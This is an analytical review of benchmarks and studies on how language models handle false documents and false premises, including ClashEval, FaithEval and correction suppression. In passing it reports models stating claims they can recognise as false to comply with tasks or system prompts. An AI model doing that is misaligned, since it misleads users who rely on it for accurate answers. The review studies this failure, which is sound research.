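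In any benchmark with planted errors, a high detection rate may mean only that the testers made the errors conspicuous, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how large the errors are. ClashEval records the size of the error in each item. According to its data card, *ClashEval Supplemental Material* (2024), each record also includes the original document, so a tester could ask the same questions with that document to count false alarms.

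*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) finds that the effect of prior knowledge depends on how the conflict arises. It tested five models newer than those in ClashEval, which date from 2024. Its 450 questions were grouped by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, a rough proxy for how well a model knows a fact. When a single contradicting sentence preceded the question, GPT-5.5 followed it almost as often for the most-viewed subjects (98.7%) as for the least-viewed (99.3%).

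How often a subject was viewed made a large difference for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.5 then followed the contradicting sentence for 94.6% of the least-viewed subjects and 71.0% of the most-viewed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped similarly, from 95.3% to 71.7%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near 95% throughout. So these models did not reliably reject false sentences about well-known facts, but some did better when they had stated the fact first.

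### Three prompts

Wu and colleagues also varied the instruction. In the standard prompt, modeled on popular RAG software, they told the model to use the retrieved context to answer. In the strict prompt, they told it to rely only on the context and not on prior knowledge. In the loose prompt, they asked it to consider the context but to use "reasonable judgment" based on its prior knowledge of the subject.

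With the loose prompt, the model followed documents less often than with the strict one, and this rate fell more steeply as the model's confidence in its closed-book answer rose. The strict prompt thus suppressed the comparison between the document and the model's own knowledge that error correction needs. None of the three prompts asked the model to report an error, so even the loose one tests something different from RGB's instruction.

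The newer models respond far more strongly to such instructions. Jeripity Venkata gave five models 100 questions, each with a false sentence. When told to use only the document, all five followed it every time. When they were warned that the document might contain errors and told to answer from their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it in 6.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick in 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%. For GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, following the document was mostly a default that a one-sentence instruction could reverse.

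### A context bias of 60.8% or 30.4%

Wu and colleagues state that GPT-4o overrode its own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time. They also report a context bias of 30.4% for the model. Both figures measure the same behavior, but with different denominators.

The table separates cases where only the closed-book answer was right from cases where only the document was right. All figures are percentages.

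| Model | Followed the false document | Gave a third answer instead | Reported context bias | Kept a wrong prior answer | Reported prior bias | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 74.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 6.5 | 30.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 61.5 |
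| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 31.3 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 26.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 50.0 |

Apart from rounding, every reported bias is half the rate in the matching subset, which is the result of pooling two subsets of equal weight. With 100 cases of each kind, GPT-4o would follow the false document in about 61 of the 100 cases where only its prior answer was right. The other 100 cases contain no false documents, so they double the denominator without adding to the count, and 61 of 200 is about 30%. A model that followed every false document would have a reported bias of only 50%.

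Wu and colleagues' printed definition doesn't require this. It restricts context bias to cases in which the document is wrong and the closed-book answer is right, which would put GPT-4o's at 60.8% or more. Taken literally, the printed formula also counts every wrong final answer, including those that match neither the document nor the closed-book answer. GPT-4o's context bias is then 67.3% and Llama-3's is 79.2%, the worst of the six models, although Llama-3 looks better than GPT-4o in the reported figures.

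Pooling with equal weights at least preserves the ranking by how often models followed false documents. Changing the weights would change the pooled figure even if the model's behavior stayed the same, so two laboratories could report very different results for the same model on the same kinds of questions. If 900 of 1,000 cases had a correct document and 100 had a false one, GPT-4o's pooled context bias would be 6.1% and its accuracy 84.5%. With the proportions reversed, its context bias would be 54.7% and its accuracy 38.5%.

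A pooled figure can still be useful to someone who knows how often their own search system returns false documents, since it then estimates how many conflicts end in a false answer. But Wu and colleagues say that their data contain far more errors than ordinary use would, and that the rates don't describe bias in ordinary use. The two subset rates are easier to apply to new settings, because a reader can combine them in the proportion that fits each one.

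We can also use those subset rates for a rough signal-detection analysis, counting a kept closed-book answer as a rejection of the document. GPT-4o rejected 32.7% of the false documents and 4.1% of the correct ones, which gives a d' of 1.29 and a c of 1.09. Claude Opus rejected 58.5% and 4.2%, for a d' of 1.94 and a c of 0.76. Claude Opus was better at telling false documents from correct ones (higher d') and less reluctant to reject documents (lower c). The rejections of correct documents come only from questions the models had answered wrongly, so these rates don't measure how often a model would reject a document that agreed with it.

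Measuring how often models follow correct documents, as well as false ones, also shows a drawback that one rate alone would hide. When the researchers added four related documents to each question, GPT-4o followed the false document in 38.3% of cases instead of 58.2% (the rates for a single document vary slightly between their analyses). Claude Opus's rate fell less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, and it followed correct documents much less often, 77.8% of the time instead of 90.1%.

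### FaithEval: credit for the false answer

FaithEval has about 4,900 items in three tasks. In one, the documents lack the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In another, two documents disagree and the model should reply "conflict". In the counterfactual task, which has about 1,000 items, a passage contradicts a widely accepted fact and the model should give the passage's answer.

FaithEval's counterfactual questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. For each question, Ming and colleagues picked a wrong option at random and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs supporting it. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the passage describes magnet experiments and shipbuilders who used magnetized wood, and the answer scored as correct is "wood is magnetic".

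The prompt tells the model to give the exact answer "using only the information provided in the context". Unlike the prompts for the other two tasks, it doesn't mention conflicts or include a way to report them.

GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a passage. When given the false passages, it gave the false answer they supported 47.5% of the time. People found the supported answer 95% of the time on a sample, so the passages were clear enough to follow. Ming and colleagues call the gap a failure of faithfulness, the ability to give answers that agree with the supplied text.

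The ranking of the 18 models changed drastically when they went from answering without passages to the counterfactual task. GPT-4o fell from first to 17th, GPT-4 Turbo fell from second to last, and Mistral 7B rose from last to third. Better knowledge might make a model harder to persuade, but not necessarily, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked third without passages and second with them.

Suppose a model answers the tree-branch question with "Wood is buoyant", the same answer it gave without the passage. FaithEval marks this wrong because the passage supports "wood is magnetic". ClashEval would mark it right because the model kept a correct prior answer despite a false document. If the model instead answers "Wood is magnetic", it passes FaithEval, but the answer counts toward its context bias on ClashEval. RGB would not count either answer as detecting an error.

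A low score on the counterfactual task therefore doesn't show how well a model corrects errors. GPT-4o did not give the false answer in 52.5% of cases, but in some of them it may have chosen a third option or declined to answer. Researchers have since reused FaithEval's items to test whether models disclose the conflict.

### Following the documents or correcting them

One argument for following the documents is that models are often wrong without them. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with an unaltered one. On questions about recent news, its score rose from 8.8% to 97.1%. A system that always overrode its documents would lose much of this gain.

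A user may also want to know what the documents claim, whether or not it is true. A lawyer who asks for a summary of the other side's argument needs the false statements left in. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for unsupported statements in model output, endorses answers that match the supplied context even when they are wrong. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests, uses FaithEval's counterfactual task and counts an answer as correct if it follows the false premise.

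Hypothetical questions are the clearest case where a model should not simply correct a false premise, because the user wants an answer that assumes it. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To give the right answer, Italy, a model has to accept the false location of Paris but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris. On yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did little better than chance when the premise contradicted their prior knowledge.

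The argument for correction is that most people who ask why a branch floats want to know about branches, not about a passage they may never read. If a drug reference lists ten times the safe dose, a system that answers faithfully repeats that dose and appears to endorse it. The user often has no way to notice the error, having used the system to avoid reading the sources. FaithEval's instruction defines what counts as obedience in its own test, but not what instruction a medical search tool should have.

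FaithEval does reward models for warning that two documents contradict each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported the conflict in 94.4% of cases and GPT-4o in 93.2%. *Thomson* (2026), which evaluates models with legal practice in mind, uses this task and the one with missing answers but leaves out the counterfactual task. Lawyers need a system that spots contradictions in a case file, but it is less clear whether the system should also contradict the file based on its prior knowledge.

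Asking a model to report conflicts can also lower its accuracy on questions with ordinary documents. When Ming and colleagues added that instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. False reports of conflict could cause such a drop, but the results don't separate them from other mistakes.

Text extraction, summaries of a particular source, fiction and hypothetical reasoning favor staying with the documents. Health questions, public search and fact-checking favor correction. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, tested models on several such tasks using the same underlying facts, and found that models had trouble both setting a passage aside and relying on it alone. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7%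 with a plausible one. When the task was to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2's own beliefs still interfered, and its score fell by about 31 points when the passage was an implausible contradiction.

*Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that making a model more factual can make it less faithful to its context. The instruction results suggest that prompting can partly avoid this trade-off, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always complied when told to rely on either the context or their own knowledge. A developer who knows what a system is for can tell the model which source to follow.

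A response can also serve both aims by giving both answers, as Pham Van and Tran's system does: "The passage attributes floating to magnetism, but branches float because wood is buoyant." Neither benchmark handles such a response well. FaithEval accepts any response that mentions the expected answer, so this one might pass or fail depending on whether the expected answer is worded as "magnetism" or "wood is magnetic". ClashEval classifies a response as giving the prior answer, the document's answer or neither, with no class for both.

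Models are only moderately good at giving both their own answer and one that contradicts it. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, a model received one passage that supported its own answer and another that contradicted it, and had to recognize both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible. In another task, the model received only the contradicting passage and had to give both the passage's answer and its own. In their mistakes on this task, the six models on average gave only the passage's answer 32.0% of the time, only their own 26.1%, and neither 41.9%.

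### Epi-Scale: right answers from altered documents

A right answer despite a false document may not be evidence that the model resisted the falsehood. Epi-Scale, a benchmark from *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026), shows why. Chen, Qian and colleagues took 2,250 items from three public question-answering and fact-checking datasets and made an altered version of each document by swapping a name or other entity, shifting a time, introducing a logical contradiction or adding distracting evidence.

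Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 44.7% of the questions correctly without any documents and 63.0% with the altered documents, so on balance the documents made it more accurate despite their errors.

Chen, Qian and colleagues suggest that many alterations changed one statement but left other evidence for the right answer in place. A model could then find the answer in the document without noticing the false statement. They add that their string-matching grader may have credited partial or hedged answers.

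The 63.0% reveals little about how often the model held on to facts it knew. It answered 44.7% of the questions correctly closed-book, so in at least 18.3% of all cases it was right with the altered document but wrong closed-book. In those cases it can't have been relying on knowledge it had shown in the closed-book test. The share of cases in which it was right both times could be anywhere from 7.7% to 44.7%, or 17% to 100% of the facts it had answered correctly closed-book. To narrow the range, a tester would have to match the two answers question by question, as ClashEval does.

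Instructions again affected accuracy. The ordinary prompt asked for an answer based on the context. Another told the model to use its own knowledge too, and to prefer the more reliable source if the context conflicted with well-established facts. This raised accuracy on altered documents from 63.0% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from swapped entities (58.4% to 79.3%) and logical contradictions (56.0% to 75.4%). Scores for shifted times and distracting evidence barely changed. The gain is only in the accuracy of answers, since the prompt didn't ask the model to tell the user about a conflict.

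A more elaborate prompt made the model state the document's answer and its own, compare them, isolate the conflicting claim and then decide. Accuracy on altered documents rose 15.1 points to 78.1%, but accuracy on clean ones fell 17.7 points, from 84.9% to 67.2%. This prompt therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the documents are altered, which is true of few search systems. Chen, Qian and colleagues don't report clean-document accuracy for the simpler instruction, so its net benefit is unknown.

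Another problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model tested, also generated the altered documents. Its falsehoods may have been unusually likely to mislead it, or they may have had familiar patterns that made them easy for it to detect. A manual check of 200 altered documents found a valid conflict in 92%, so some of the altered cases probably contained no real conflict.

In reruns with the ordinary prompt, three Claude models scored between 76.0% and 79.4% on the altered documents, well above Gemini's 63.0%. This fits the suspicion that the texts, which Gemini wrote, were especially misleading for Gemini. But the Claude models may instead have known more of the answers, and the study doesn't report their closed-book scores.

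## False claims inside routine task requests

False statements can also come from the user. Asked to describe the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. But when the same request came from a user who was writing a literature review, specified a format and told the model to stick to the outline, DeepSeek described the car's "public debut" in 2008.

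The example comes from *Knowing but Not Correcting*, in which Chen and colleagues (not the team behind RGB) call this failure *correction suppression*. In correction suppression, a model challenges a false claim in a bare request but accepts the same claim when the request looks like ordinary work.

### The same premise alone and in a task

The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 requests that each contain a false premise, and then reviewed them by hand. Some premises attach a wrong date, number or name to something real. Others are invented outright, such as a 2024 merger between OpenAI and Anthropic. Each of eight models received every request alone and also inside a task, which added three things:

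- a background, such as "I'm a grad student"
- an output specification, which sets the format, length or tone
- a scope instruction, which discourages unsolicited comment, such as "no disclaimers needed"

Neither version asks whether the claim is true. Even the bare request takes the 2008 launch for granted, so the model has to raise the problem unprompted in both conditions. The measure is:

suppression rate = premises corrected alone but accepted in a task ÷ premises corrected alone

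GPT-5.1 corrected 289 premises alone and accepted 259 of those in a task, which gives 259 ÷ 289 = 89.6%.

| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected in tasks | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% (259 of 289) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% (236 of 281) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% (199 of 240) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% (224 of 276) |
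| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% (137 of 289) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% (134 of 291) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% (92 of 297) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% (57 of 296) |

Like ClashEval, this design checks the model's knowledge of each item. Gemini 3 Flash failed to correct 60 premises even when they were presented alone, perhaps because it lacked the relevant knowledge. Those 60 lower its correction rate in tasks but are excluded from its suppression rate. It had already challenged the other 240, so a lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for why it later accepted 199 of them.

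"Corrected" is a generous label here, because the judge, a language model that is told what is false in each request, also accepts a refusal or a statement that the claim cannot be verified. A model that declines to summarize an invented 2026 lecture may have no information about it. The figures in the "alone" column are therefore closer to detection rates than to correction rates. There are also no matching requests with true premises, so we don't know how often these models would challenge a correct date.

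### Up to ten attempts per premise

Chen and colleagues tried up to ten randomly assembled task versions of each false premise, but tried the bare request only once. They counted a premise as suppressed if GPT-5.1 fully accepted it in *any* of the task versions, so the 89.6% is not the rate at which the model accepted false premises on a single attempt.

If a model accepts a false claim with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it accepts the claim at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.896 gives p ≈ 0.20. So a model that accepts a false claim one time in five could have an at-least-once acceptance rate close to 90%.

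The "corrected in tasks" column follows the same rule. It gives the share of premises that a model corrected alone and then never fully accepted in any attempt, not the share of task responses that contained a correction. For GPT-5.1, 289 − 259 leaves 30 premises, or 10.0% of 300, and the same subtraction reproduces the figure for every model in the table.

A separate experiment comes closer to that. The team added the parts of the task one at a time and reported how often each model stated the false claim as fact, apparently based on one response per premise. The table shows the results for five of the six models.

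| Model | Bare request | Length limit only | Scope instruction only | All parts | Suppression rate, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.7% | 9.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% | 89.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.0% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 50.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 17.7% | 14.3% | 58.3% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3% | 24.7% | 28.7% | 60.0% | 84.0% |

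GPT-5.1 has the worst suppression rate, but in a single full task it accepted false claims half as often as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's rate rose from 60% on one attempt to 84% over ten. Independent attempts would have raised it to more than 99.9%, so the attempts can't be independent. DeepSeek seems to fail repeatedly on the same premises and consistently reject others, while GPT-5.1 fails less often but on a wider range. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to a user who sends one request, while the ten-attempt figure better measures how many false claims a model can be led to accept by harmless changes of wording.

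Trying each bare request only once, while rewording the task, also inflates the contrast. Grok accepted 5.0% of false premises with no task around them. At that rate, it would accept about 40% of premises at least once over ten independent rewordings. A fairer baseline would have reworded each bare request as many times as the task. With a single attempt at each, acceptance still rises from 0.7% to 30.0% for GPT-5.1 and from 1.3% to 58.3% for Gemini, so the task has a large effect even without rewording.

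### When the user asks for no comment

A model that adds no disclaimers after being told "no disclaimers needed" is following instructions. If this kind of scope instruction caused the whole effect, correction suppression would mostly be instruction following.

Averaged over the six models, adding only the scope instruction to the bare request raised acceptance of false claims by 10.1 percentage points. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, a style directive by 6.1, a required format by 3.3, a request for brevity by 2.2 and the background by 0.4. These increases add up to 31.0 points, close to the 32.6 for the full task. On these numbers, scope instructions account for about a third of the increase, although Chen and colleagues call them the primary driver. The team didn't run the full task with only the scope instruction removed, which would have tested this directly.

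Stronger wording has a much larger effect. With a 50-word limit and no scope instruction, GPT-5.1 accepted 10.3% of the false premises. The rate was 18.3% with a mild instruction such as "without any extra explanations", 61.0% when the user also said there was no need to verify the basics, and 90.0% when the user asked for everything to be stated as fact without caveats. It fell to 38.0% when the user told the model to ignore its safety guidelines and not question the premise. The team suspects that such an explicit demand triggers refusals learned in safety training.

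The middle of this scale is hard to interpret. According to the experiment's description, no level included a user background, but in the sample prompt for one level, the user claims to be an MIT professor writing for a peer-reviewed journal. GPT-5.1 accepted 87.3% at that level, and some of that rise may be deference to a claimed expert.

An instruction not to comment justifies leaving out a warning, but not writing a false date. The model could have followed the instruction and stayed accurate by describing the Model S as a 2012 car without comment. The judge has a separate category for such silent corrections and doesn't count them as acceptance. The invented merger can't be corrected silently, because any truthful response has to contradict the user. That may be why Qwen3.5-9B did worst on nonexistent product versions, accepting 68.4% of them. But it also accepted 54.2% of the wrong dates,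 which are among the easiest errors to correct silently.

With a mild scope instruction in place, Gemini accepted 14.7% of the premises with no length limit, 29.3% under a 50-word limit and 39.5% under a 3,000-word limit. A lack of space doesn't explain the results either, since 3,000 words leaves plenty of room for a correction. Stating any length may make the request look more like a piece of writing to be delivered, though the experiment can't confirm that.

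### Evidence from inside the model

Chen and colleagues argue that the model detects a false premise whether it appears alone or inside a task, and that the task changes only what the model does next. They examined the internals of Qwen3.5-9B, using the 134 premises that it had corrected when they appeared alone but accepted when they appeared in a task.

They first measured the probability the model assigned to the words of each false claim. These probabilities were nearly the same in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.96 across the pairs. The model's hidden states at those words (the lists of numbers that encode the text) were also almost identical, with a similarity above 0.99 at every layer. The team concludes that the task did not keep the model from detecting the error.

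That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. Qwen processes text from left to right, so later text can't change the model's state at an earlier word. In the sample prompts, the background comes before the false claim, and the output specification and scope instruction come after it. For prompts laid out this way, a match was close to guaranteed for the output specification and scope instruction, and the comparison could only have detected an effect of the background, which changed the models' behavior least.

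Surprise also doesn't show that a model recognized a falsehood, because a rare name or an awkward phrase raises it too. The team compared false claims only with other false claims. To show that the model registered the error, they would have needed to find higher surprise at the false claims than at true versions of the same requests, with 2012 in place of 2008.

The second line of evidence is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words as it processes later ones. At the end of the prompt, just before Qwen answers, its early layers gave the false claim about 0.6 times as much attention in the task version as in the bare one, while its later layers gave it 2 to 2.3 times as much. In the team's account, the task draws attention away from the claim while the model is forming its response, and the attention returns too late. But their score multiplies the average attention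 per word by the length of the prompt. Doubling the prompt's length would double the score even if each false word got the same attention, so some of the late increase may reflect length alone.

Qwen's internal states at the end of the prompt also separated clearly into two groups at the middle layers. Chen and colleagues interpret these as an intention to correct and an intention to comply. But the first group contains only bare requests and the second only tasks, so the difference in prompts alone may explain the separation. Qwen also corrected 157 premises in tasks, and adding those examples would show whether the separation depends on Qwen's response or on the prompt's wording.

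Intervening in the model gives better evidence than observing it. The team averaged the difference between the two groups' internal states over 30 separate pairs and added the result to Qwen's eleventh layer as it answered. The model then challenged 58.2% of the 134 false premises, which had been selected because it originally accepted them all. When told to check the facts instead, it challenged 20.5%. The intervention also cut Qwen's accuracy on a sample of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning exam, from 77.6% to 61.0%. The model can therefore still be pushed to correct a false premise within the task, but the test again included no true premises, so it could not measure false alarms.

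*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compares 500 Reddit questions that contain a false presupposition with 500 that don't, though these are ordinary questions and not task requests. A signal extracted from the models' internal states ranked a false-premise question above a sound one about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. No signal taken from the models' outputs did as well. When asked outright whether the premises were sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the false ones 0.84. These results support a weaker version of the claim that models recognize false premises without correcting them, namely that their internal states contain more information about the premises than their answers reveal. But 70% corresponds to a d' of only about 0.74, so the models may have barely recognized the false premise in many of these questions.

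### False premises in ordinary questions

People also build false claims into questions without giving any instructions about the answer. In *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) tested 15 models on queries containing misinformation that circulates online, such as how far to live from 5G towers to avoid radiation. Of the 2,691 queries, 309 come from real conversations with chatbots and 222 from social media. GPT-4 wrote the rest, following patterns in the real ones.

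The researchers graded responses from 1, for accepting or reinforcing the false claim, to 5, for a full and accurate correction. On queries that assume the claim, OpenAI's o1 did best, but 25.8% of its responses scored 1, compared with 37.3% for GPT-4 and 57% for Llama 3.1 70B. All the models did much better when the user asked whether the claim was true. When the researchers put the same claims into several kinds of query, questions that presuppose the claim were the hardest, and about 60% of responses spread the misinformation.

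None of these failures required an instruction to withhold comment, so obedience to such instructions can't fully explain them. Missing knowledge can't either. In a multiple-choice test that asked directly about true and false claims, Llama 3.1 70B judged 81.8% correctly. If that rate held for the claims in the queries, and every misjudged claim led to a bad response, missing knowledge would explain 18 of the 57 points. In the other 39, the model would have reinforced something it could identify as false. This is a rough estimate, because Guo and colleagues compare overall rates, whereas Chen and colleagues match each response to the model's own verdict. Knowledge does matter for recent claims. On misinformation that first appeared in 2025, after most of the models' training data ended, most models scored 1 more than 70% of the time.

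A correction rate for bare requests, such as the high "corrected alone" figures, depends heavily on which falsehoods the testers chose. In Chen and colleagues' test, the small Llama 3.1 8B challenged 96.3% of the false premises in bare requests, but a much larger Llama 3.1 model reinforced most of the misinformation in Guo and colleagues' questions. Progress between model generations can't explain the difference, since both models are from the same generation. The invented mergers and wrong launch dates are probably easier to spot than health rumors that many people believe, and the two teams also grade differently.

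Two other studies include requests without errors, which makes it possible to distinguish failing to notice an error from being reluctant to mention it. *RPCBench* (2026) puts flawed premises into requests for recommendations. On 400 matched pairs, its 11 models overall detected 49.45% of the flawed premises and raised false alarms on 0.55% of the clean requests. These rates give a d' of about 2.5 and a c of about 1.3, meaning that the models distinguished flawed from clean requests quite well but were reluctant to flag flaws. With a threshold midway between the two groups, they would detect about 90% of the flaws but raise false alarms on about 10% of clean requests.

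*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, many about things that don't exist, but wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. Comparable small models invented answers 43 to 62 percentage points less often, so small size alone doesn't cause this behavior.

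To check two remedies, Guo and colleagues added questions with true premises. One remedy has the model classify whether a query contains misinformation, then warns the model. The other supplies search results. These improved GPT-4's results by 13.4% and 15.7% while keeping what the researchers consider reasonable performance on the true premises. More than half of the responses still scored 1 or 2.

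### Developers' own tests

Anthropic has tested its models on false premises before release and published results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test that presents each premise twice, once in a direct question ("Does X exist?") and once in a question that assumes it ("How is X usually applied?"). The *honesty rate* is the share of premises that the model rejects both times. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, followed by Mythos 5, with Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 behind them.

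*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the April card for Mythos Preview, reports 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5 in an earlier round of the test. Anthropic had just made the test harder, so these figures can't be compared with those in older cards.

Unlike the suppression rate, the honesty rate counts missing knowledge as a failure. Suppose a model rejects 80 of 100 false premises both when asked about them directly and when a question assumes them. It may have rejected the other 20 only when asked directly, which means it suppressed 20% of its corrections, or it may have believed them all along and suppressed nothing. Anthropic describes the first pattern as dishonest, but the honesty rate is the same in both cases. Publishing the rejection rate for direct questions alongside the honesty rate would distinguish them. The card also mentions no true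 premises in this test, so it gives no false alarm rate.

A second version gives the model a science or mathematics problem and the user's wrong answer, sometimes with pressure to agree. It scores whether the model reaches the right answer, so a response can pass without telling the user that their answer was wrong. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview scored about the same, and both scored higher than the Opus models.

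The same card includes a test closer to routine work. The model receives a dataset and existing analysis code, one of which has a planted flaw, and the user asks only for the analysis. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 identified the flaw every time. In one case, the code counted two people with no recorded age as zero years old. Opus 4.8 fixed this and told the user. Mythos 5 left it in place, called it a convention and mentioned that the zeros lowered the results. Both warned the user, but a hurried reader could easily mistake Mythos 5's warning for a minor note.

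A routine task therefore doesn't always suppress a correction. But these flaws were obvious, and Anthropic describes this group of tests as relatively simple. The published example also has no instruction to keep quiet, and its error was in the materials rather than in a claim the user made. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, so we can't say which of them led to the correction.

The later cards, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, do not list a section on false premises. The September card does report that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knows to be false when a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) calls for it and the model judges the harm to be low. A wrong launch date in a literature review would probably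 count as low harm.

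## Documents that contradict what the model has been shown to know

People can also pass on a false claim unknowingly when they ask for help with a document that contains one. Luo and colleagues, at the company Faculty AI, tested how five models handle such requests in health, economics and psychology. They used only facts that all five models had been shown to know, and scored both the answer each model gave and what it told the user about the conflict between the document and the fact. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

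### Checking every fact with every model

The team started with 150 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. A language model found that 142 of them had a wrong option that could pass as a credible claim and matter to a real decision. The five models then answered each of these questions several times without a document, and the team kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

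This knowledge check covers every question, unlike RGB's, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain a missed error. All five models are also tested on the same questions, which makes their scores easier to compare.

The accuracy filter removed 56 of the 142 usable questions, or 39%, because at least one model failed on them. The results therefore provide little evidence about facts that only the best models know.

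The check is also less strict than it sounds. In one experiment, each model answered each question five times and needed only four right answers to pass. A model that gets a question right only 60% of the time would pass about a third of the time. The check also shows the model the answer options, and picking the right answer from a list is easier than recalling it while reading a document that may never mention it.

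Another approach is to determine separately for each model which questions it can already answer. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, did this with questions about news events, calling a question "known" if the model answered it correctly without a passage. They then supplied a false passage and measured how often the model adopted the passage's answer. They used two prompts. In one, they let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed. In the other, they told it to check whether the passage was trustworthy, but to treat the passage as the primary basis for its decision. The table covers 1,825 questions about events from before the models' training data ended.

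| Model | Questions known | Adopted false answer, unknown | Adopted false answer, known | Known, with the checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,422 | 76.4% | 33.1% | 70.4% |
| o4-mini | 1,139 | 53.8% | 21.9% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1,091 | 94.0% | 74.1% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 959 | 92.8% | 70.0% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 749 | 91.6% | 63.2% | 79.6% |

If Lai and Huang had kept only the questions that all five models knew, at most 749 would have remained. Sorting by model keeps all the questions, but each model then has a different set of "known" questions, and GPT-5.1's probably includes more obscure facts than DeepSeek's. Their check also relies on a single answer per question.

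Knowing the fact helped every model, but all of them still adopted some false answers. With the checking prompt, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer to 552 questions it had answered correctly under the first prompt. It answered 546 of those correctly when a third prompt warned of misleading passages and told it to put its own knowledge first, so it still had the knowledge.

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) also count only the questions that each model first answered correctly. They gave 11 model configurations medical exam questions with one added false sentence supporting a wrong option, and the configurations abandoned 51.5% of their right answers on average. The models switched to the option that the sentence supported in 45.4% of cases and to another wrong option in 6.1%, though part of the 6.1% may be ordinary variation between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored almost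 the same on the original questions (83.5% and 81.3%), but Gemini lost 65.0% of its right answers and GPT-5.4 lost 36.1%.

### From a wrong exam answer to a document

One question Luo and colleagues used describes an 18-year-old with a stab wound to the chest. He is in shock, with swollen neck veins, normal breath sounds, and inaudible heart sounds. These signs suggest that blood is filling the sac around his heart. The right answer is pericardiocentesis, which drains that sac. The screening model chose thoracentesis, which drains the space around a lung, as the wrong answer to build on.

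A language model then wrote a confident passage in support of thoracentesis. It also wrote one in support of the right answer, under the same instructions and without being told which answer was correct. A second step turned each passage into three documents:

- **Casual:** a three-sentence LinkedIn post with an invented author and reaction counts.
- **Medium:** a short encyclopedia-style article with at least five citations.
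- **Formal:** a professional paper with at least eight references.

The medium article on the stab wound dismisses the normal breath sounds as "deceptively preserved" and cites a real trauma manual from the American College of Surgeons.

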